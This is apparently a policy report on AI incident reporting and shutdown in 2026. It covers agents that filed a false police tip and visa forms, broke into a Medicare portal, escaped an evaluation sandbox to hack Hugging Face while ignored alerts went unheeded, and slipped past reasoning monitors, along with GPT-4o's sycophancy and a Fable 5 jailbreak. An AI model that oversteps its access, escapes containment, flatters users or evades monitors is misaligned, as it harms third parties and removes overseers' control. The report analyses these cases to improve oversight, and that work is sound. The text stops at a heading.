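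**Knowing where to report.** California has an online portal where developers and the public can confidentially report "critical safety incidents", according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). That category excludes most everyday harm. Reporting to the developer may not help either. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers have difficulty observing incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They want reporting to cover every company involved in deploying a model. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop also asked for clear responsibilities across vendors, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

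**Being willing to report.** The company involved often knows the most about what went wrong and has the most to lose by disclosing it. Hoefer notes that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help other developers prevent similar incidents, but they also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations so that the findings stay legally privileged. This ordinary legal advice could keep useful findings from other developers.

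**Acting on the report.** The people who receive a report can also fail to act on it promptly. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* describes how Claude got around a paywall in Georgia to collect total vote counts for a statistics project. Anthropic told the Georgia secretary of state's office and the White House. Federal officials urged the state to disclose the incident, according to an unnamed source, but three weeks later it had not done so.

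### Three cases from 2026

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the Philadelphia tip in July, during an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic stopped the test when it discovered the tip on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

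PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it found most of its cases of this kind through the transcript search it began in July. The company searched for severe incidents before milder ones. A false web form was a mild case, so this order probably added to the delay.

The visa case also came from a test. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Claude submitted 20 visa applications, which the department did not process because they were incomplete. PJ Media notes that Anthropic did not say which agency received the practice form, so the link between the two accounts is likely but not certain.

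Press accounts disagree about when the 20 visa applications were submitted. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026. The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and the company contacted the State Department on 8 October. The longest delay was therefore about 14 months by PJ Media's dates, or about five by HuffPost Greece's.

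The Australian case is the best documented, because a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The agent was researching medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.

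OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours. Over the next few days, staff confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email and 92 days after the break-in itself.

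| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the agency affected | Total | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | up to 54 days | at least 29 days | 83 days | OpenAI |
| Visa forms | unclear | about one to two weeks | unclear | Anthropic |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, counts one more day for the Medicare case because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

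None of the affected agencies found its own case. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. Developers found all three cases by searching records they already had. Those searches were a late form of monitoring, and the official notifications that followed were incident reports only in that a company passed on what it had found.

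The immediate harm was small in each case. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and Anthropic said its cases had minimal real-world effects. But the delay in Australia created a separate risk, because the vulnerability the agent had used was apparently still open in September. For at least four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way to break into a government server that the government didn't know about.

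These lags are probably shorter than those of similar incidents overall, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. If a similar incident happened in July and nobody has noticed it, its lag is already longer than that of the Philadelphia case. All three cases also arose in testing, where no customer was watching the agent's work. A customer might have noticed a strange form submission sooner or might not have checked the agent's work at all.

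### What the law requires

Reporting laws mostly regulate what companies do after they discover an incident. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of frontier models, which take enormous amounts of computing power to train. The EU's AI Act puts its main monitoring and reporting duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, lists New York's deadlines.

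| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
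| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Nobody, but providers of high-risk systems must monitor them | Performance throughout the system's life | Continuous | When the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the provider, or in some cases the user organisation, becomes aware |
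| US guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | No fixed number of days | No legal clock |

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. New York borrowed much of this approach. The false tip, the visa forms and the Medicare break-in don't appear to meet the definition.

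Articles 72 and 73 of the EU rules will have little effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply. The two articles were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Article 55 has separately required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025.

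The US guidance covers far more kinds of event than the state laws. Under the guidance, a significant uninstructed action can be a control incident even if it breaks only an implicit limit on the task. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like such an incident. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. The Business Times reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid forms. Whether the tip counts depends on how broadly "implicit limit" is read.

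An event counts as a near miss only if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. According to National Law Review, the guidance calls for companies to share near misses voluntarily with NIST and the National Security Agency, and to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised. The definition excludes harm caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, because the agent was then doing what someone told it to do, though a victim may be unable to tell whether the agent had been given such instructions.

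A week before the guidance came out, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and said this was "not optional". PJ Media notes that the unit did not specify a penalty for failing to do so.

### Why a reporting deadline does not speed up discovery

A reporting deadline limits the time from discovery to notification, but not the time it takes to discover the incident. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to all three cases, the Philadelphia police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81, and Services Australia after about 57 days instead of 83. The reduction is larger for Services Australia because OpenAI waited so long to notify it after discovering the break-in. A 15-day deadline would have changed nothing in Philadelphia and saved about two weeks in Australia.

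Deadlines of this kind may discourage a company from looking for incidents, because a developer that never searches its transcripts avoids the many deadlines that weekly searches would trigger. New York's wording partly deals with this. A developer can't delay its report by declining to make a formal decision, because the deadline also starts running once it has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. But the deadline gives the developer no reason to look for those facts.

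US health privacy law has a stricter test for data breaches. It treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it through reasonable diligence. An AI law could use the same test, but courts would need some idea of how much monitoring is reasonable. Article 72 of the EU Act is more direct, because it requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. It is the only binding rule in the table aimed at faster discovery, but it will not cover internal tests like those in the three cases.

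The information New York requires in incident reports will not let it measure how long developers take to discover an incident. IRMI's list of what a report must include has the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not the date of discovery. Adding that date would take developers almost no effort, and regulators could then see which companies take months to notice their own incidents.

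### Harm that users do not recognise

In the three cases, outsiders had little chance to notice. A user in a conversation sees every word but may still not recognise harm. Anthropic tested something close to this in *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study of "disempowerment", where a chatbot distorts someone's beliefs about reality, replaces their value judgements, or leads them to act against their values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded theory about being watched, or write a message to the user's partner that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

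The researchers had AI models classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, about one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and about one in 6,000 for distorted actions. These rates are low, but the first still amounts to more than 1,100 conversations in the sample.

The study also found that users rated these conversations higher than others, which suggests that they did not recognise this kind of harm as it happened. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgements or on words it had written for them, and some of these users said they regretted it. But ratings stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

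Thumbs-up ratings differ from incident reports, and only some users give them. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards. Some users may have rated a conversation highly because it helped them. Still, the results are fairly good evidence that complaints would miss much of this harm, and that the complaints a company did receive would mislead it. A company that used ratings to decide what to fix might ignore these conversations or train its model to produce more of them.

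When the harm is to someone's beliefs, the person best placed to report it is the one the chatbot has convinced. A friend or relative may notice, but usually has not seen the conversation. Automated analysis found these cases without a complaint, but it could not confirm most of them without asking the people involved.

### What public databases can show

Some incidents reach the public through the press, and two large databases collect them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news stories. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, takes submissions that editors check. Both can show that a type of failure has happened, what led up to it, and whether it has happened at more than one company. For example, any company with a coding agent can test its own controls against the case in the PocketOS entry.

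Neither database can show how often a type of failure happens. The number of published incidents depends on three things:

*published incidents = amount of use × rate of harm × share of harm that gets published*

In an invented example, assistant A has 50 published incidents in 50 million sessions, and assistant B has 10 in 5 million. A looks five times as dangerous by simple count, but B looks twice as dangerous per session. If journalists follow A closely, so that 10% of its harmful events are published against 2% of B's, then each assistant caused 500 harmful events, and B's true rate per session is ten times A's. Usage figures would correct for the difference in sessions. Correcting for the difference in publication requires knowing the share of harmful events that goes unpublished, which a company could estimate by monitoring a random sample of sessions.

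Trends over time are just as hard to read. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the true number is probably above 80. Many of those disclosures came from searches of old records. A chart of incidents by publication date would therefore show a jump in the summer of 2026 even if agents had misbehaved at the same rate all year. Charting incidents by when they occurred would help, but the most recent months would always look safer than they were, because people would not yet have found all the incidents.

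Official figures will have some of the same gaps. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later and will contain only anonymised totals. With definitions this narrow, either report could list no incidents, and readers would learn very little from that about agents that break into websites.

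### Proposals for better reporting

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI proposed changes to US state and EU reporting rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper notes that the public learned of recent incidents through outside research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, even though several places already had reporting laws. California officials, for instance, judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold.

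GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would close a gap, since all three cases above came from tests. Near misses would also give regulators more to learn from. If there were a hundred for every harmful incident, regulators would see as many near misses in a month as harmful incidents in about eight years. The benefit depends on whether near misses have the same causes as serious incidents, which nobody has yet shown for AI agents.

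Requiring companies to report every near miss could produce too many reports. Anthropic has reported attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but that could still mean up to 10,000 attempts in 100 million completions. If each counted as a near miss, a small state office could not read all the reports. Regulators could instead ask for individual reports of serious near misses and totals for the rest. The totals would still make a company with good monitoring look worse than one with poor monitoring, unless each company also had to state how much it had checked.

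GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Companies have investigated some incidents voluntarily, but GovAI argues that the limited scope of those investigations left important questions unanswered. Anthropic's first explanation of why its models attacked real companies was more flattering than its later one, which supports the case for outside scrutiny.

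Investigators would face problems, however. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Matias and Zhang add that training may give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that there are no accepted standards for analysing an incident afterwards. Even an honest, independent investigator could therefore reach the wrong conclusion. GovAI's proposal that developers preserve specified data would help, but keeping more records conflicts with privacy rules that require companies to store less.

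The most contentious proposal is probably safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. The case for it is partly financial, because New York can fine a large developer only up to $1 million for a first failure to report. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the state will find out, its expected fine is at most $100,000. If filing a report would add more than that to its expected legal costs, the company has a financial reason not to file. Matias and Zhang also think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

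Safe harbour could reduce that reason, but it could also weaken the threat of lawsuits, which encourages companies to prevent harm. A victim might lose compensation because the company had confessed. Much depends on what the protection covers. A rule that stopped regulators from adding a penalty because of the report itself would leave victims free to sue over the harm. Full immunity for the underlying conduct would be much harder to defend, especially if a company could get it by reporting just before a journalist published the story. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which seems sensible given how little anyone knows about safe harbour's effect on reporting.

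Matias and Zhang prefer to make reporting less burdensome and to set strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. Higher fines or a better chance of catching silent companies would also give companies more reason to report. But safe harbour and larger fines affect only what a company does with an incident it already knows about. Even with complete legal protection in July, Anthropic would not have known about the Philadelphia tip until somebody searched the transcripts.

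## What does the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident show?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during internal evaluations, not in a customer product. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and were looking for the answers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

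The case is unusually informative because OpenAI's staff, its security tools and the victim all detected signs of trouble, at different times. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives many of the times to the minute, so the delays are easy to calculate.

### Warnings before the break-in

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software store, and saw agents using the internet without permission. In many of these training runs, agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

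On 27 June, 32 days later, a security tool raised an alert about network scanning in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents carried on.

OpenAI does not appear to have explained this decision. Staff may have seen the scanning as part of the test, since agents taking a hacking test are bound to set off hacking alarms.

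On 4 July, the agents used the software store so heavily that it crashed. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders in June. They fixed the weakness the agents had used, but the same model resumed work and found other weaknesses. The pause from 5 to 7 July therefore achieved little, and a pause on 27 June might have achieved no more unless staff had used it to find out what the agents were doing.

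Outsiders cannot check much of this account. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page review of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to cover only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the signs in May or the response from 19 July. The reviewers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had investigated the incident.

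### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI dates the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face's analysis dates the start of the hacking to 9 July.

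Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it around 11 July, which was very quick by OpenAI's dates. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July. KQED quotes its statement that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was probably responsible, but not whose it was.

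On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models, which were still attacking its internal systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the software store.

OpenAI was somewhat lucky to get this alert. The agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own network, and that attack was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would probably never have received the alert and might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face.

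On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

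Hugging Face's report was the first public sign of the attack, but it did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents because it did not identify them. Hugging Face could protect its own servers without knowing who was attacking them, but it would have needed the attacker's name to get the agents shut down.

OpenAI's general security monitoring raised two alerts before the break-in, so it did better than this late discovery suggests. But it apparently raised none about the break-in itself, and its third alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

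OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misaligned behaviour. Before July, they covered most internal use of coding agents and many of the most advanced training runs, but not these evaluations, so they caught none of the misaligned behaviour there. It is less clear whether they covered the training runs in which the first signs appeared in May.

### How long the stop took

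OpenAI's responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Some of the delay may be because the alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and created a new administrator account. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test.

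Stopping the model took longer than stopping the test because OpenAI was also using it and related models for other research. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads involving this family of models and locked down the model weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the main research model, along with work on models derived from it. It is unclear how much of this work was still running after the shutdown reported on 23 July.

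On 29 July, OpenAI staff found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of traffic. The shutdown reported on 23 July had therefore been incomplete. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from the leftover checkpoint, but a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in six days. The company is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

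| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see first signs, about 26 May | Security alert, 27 June | 32 days |
| Security alert, 27 June | Break-in begins, 11 July | 14 days |
| Security alert, 27 June | OpenAI starts stopping runs, 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Security alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Break-in begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days |
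| Break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 4 days |
| Security alert, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping runs, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Security alert, 19 July | Staff report model family shut down, 23 July | 4 days |
| Security alert, 19 July | Training and inference stop, 25 July | 6 days |
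| Security alert, 19 July | Leftover checkpoint shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

The most troubling delay is the 22 days after the June alert. A more sensitive detector would not have shortened it, because someone able to act already knew that the agents were misusing the software store. OpenAI's August rule requires a pause after a severe alert unless staff can quickly show that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the company had classed the alert as severe.

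### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident leaves out deceptive behaviour during evaluations. Mission Local quotes the office as saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

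LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it far from clear whether the break-in triggered the incident-reporting laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that reporting duties under the EU's rules for powerful general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model. Those duties might still apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack and OpenAI sells a version of it with more safeguards.

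A broader reporting law would probably not have prevented the break-in. If California's 15-day deadline had started with the June alert, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began. If it had started on 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled the software store, the report would have been due on 20 July. To prevent the break-in, regulators would have needed to learn of the problem within days and then persuade OpenAI to stop the tests.

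Mandatory reporting would be more useful for incidents that a company does not disclose voluntarily. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

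### Would the newer monitors have caught it?

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its staged monitoring and replayed the agents' recorded activity through it. According to Business Today, the expanded system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken as long to respond as they did on 19 July, they would have begun shutting down the runs about a day before the breach.

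The size of this margin depends on which escape OpenAI counted. According to its technical report, agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face. The replay's figure of 30 hours fits better with another escape on the night of 9 July. Either margin would have left enough time to stop the agents.

OpenAI also tested its coding product's automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before they are carried out. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. A block would not have depended on someone deciding to stop the run, as the June alert did.

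A replay is still much weaker evidence than catching a new incident. OpenAI knew what the agents had done and used that knowledge to help its monitor catch more of the same kinds of behaviour in old records. Those improvements probably helped the monitor in the replay too, but a monitor tuned to one incident may still miss a new one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a monitor is good at catching new incidents. A good monitor would pass a replay of the old incident 99% of the time, and a poor one tuned to that incident would pass 90% of the time. Passing the replay then raises the chance that the monitor is good only from 50% to 52%. If a good monitor catches 80% of new incidents and a poor one catches 20%, catching one new incident raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

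The replay also doesn't show whether the security team would have acted on an alert, or how many false alarms it would have been handling at the time. It shows that an alert would have reached the team, but the alert on 27 June reached people too, and they let the run continue. Diario TI adds that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

The detection in September 2026 is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance that anything would happen. As section 1 described, monitors flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In July, 11.5 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them, so detection in September was more than 1,000 times faster.

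However, this was one success on a kind of behaviour that OpenAI had spent the summer preparing for. Catching one case out of one is statistically consistent with monitors that catch as few as 5% of such cases, and the company could not have announced any escapes that its monitors missed. The case is little evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of harm.

OpenAI also responded better to the alert. In June, staff investigated a correct alert and let the agents continue. After the September alert, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers around them.

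## How quickly can an AI system be stopped, and at what cost?

Stopping a product, unlike OpenAI's September pause in training, disrupts the people who rely on it, so a company needs ways to stop the harm while keeping as much of the product running as possible.

### From one session to the whole model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave the first full account of how an AI developer could limit or withdraw a model after releasing it. They describe five kinds of step, which a company can combine: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, political groups use a company's agents to destabilise a small country. The company lowers the number of requests users can make per hour but exempts customers it has approved in advance,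 such as emergency services.

The table lists the main steps from narrow to broad. Companies rarely publish how long the narrower ones take, so some of the speeds are estimates.

| Step | Who can take it | How fast | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or end a session | The user, the provider or an automatic monitor | Probably seconds | One user waits |
| Ban an account or cancel its access key | The provider, or a business for its own staff | Probably minutes; Anthropic took 90 minutes after a tip about contractors misusing a key | One customer loses access |
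| Remove a tool or feature | The provider, or the business that connected the tool | Probably minutes to hours | Every user loses one function |
| Restore an earlier model | The provider | About 24 hours for GPT-4o in 2025 | Users lose recent improvements |
| Withdraw a model | The provider, sometimes on a government's orders | Under five hours for Claude Fable 5 in 2026 | Every user loses the model |

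Withdrawing a model is the broadest step, but it is faster than restoring an earlier model because the provider only has to refuse requests. Restoring one requires moving all the traffic to a different model without breaking the service.

Some of these steps can be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for failures that spread quickly and for cases where a system crosses a threshold the company has promised to respect. People still need to be able to stop the system themselves, because the monitor may miss the problem or the decision may need careful thought.

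*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later included these steps in a broader plan with several layers of defence, and stresses that they depend on preset thresholds and on continuous logging and monitoring. So a company that relies on rapid shutdown still needs some monitoring, or at least good records, to know what to shut down. Since then, much of the practical detail has come from companies that had to stop something.

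### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

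The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also a poor guide to harm in Anthropic's disempowerment study. OpenAI had added such ratings to its training rewards, which probably made the flattery worse, so the ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem in the trial.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and spent the weekend watching early use and feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model was in use for about five days, including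 more than three before the first fix.

User feedback worked fairly well here, probably because the change was sudden and many people noticed it. A model that became more flattering over several months might have drawn fewer complaints. The stop also caused little disruption, since users returned to a version they had used the week before.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found they could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called government officials about this on the evening of 11 June.

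At 1 p.m. Eastern time the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not comply until it received a formal order, at 5:21 p.m. according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 9:59 p.m., requests to either model returned an error directing users to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Anthropic had therefore withdrawn both models worldwide within four hours and 38 minutes of the order.

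The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A company can partly stop a system only if it has already built a way to separate the users or functions it needs to cut off.

The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

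Nobody seems to have published an estimate of users' total losses, but there are a few individual accounts. theahura (2026), in *Tech Things*, describes an agent that stopped while working on a computer game. The developer suspected a login problem, tried another way of paying for access and began debugging the team's own software before a friend mentioned the government's order. A clearer error message would have saved that time. Cheong and Applegate, in *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project*, report that Sean McDonnell, a British business owner, also lost access partway through a project but had a backup plan.

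These losses were small, partly because Anthropic's other models kept running. It is harder to estimate the loss to organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did. They were without it for about two weeks or longer, and any weakness they would have found in that time stayed open unless they found it another way.

Fable 5 was also less convenient when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. *Fable's return and fallout* mentions users who thought the model performed worse. Subscribers got fewer free days than Anthropic first offered, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans and gave other subscribers a $100 credit. Willison (2026),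 in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this mainly to competition from other models, so it was probably not meant as compensation.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be $93 billion in May 2027, the same as before the withdrawal, because most of the business ran on other models. FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by then from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic went public in November. It warned investors in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

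Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The report also included code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

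The public evidence about what the technique could do favours Anthropic. But most of it comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials may have known something they did not share.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic proposes that only the most severe class require countermeasures as soon as the company has confirmed the severity. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added ability.

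### Pauses inside OpenAI

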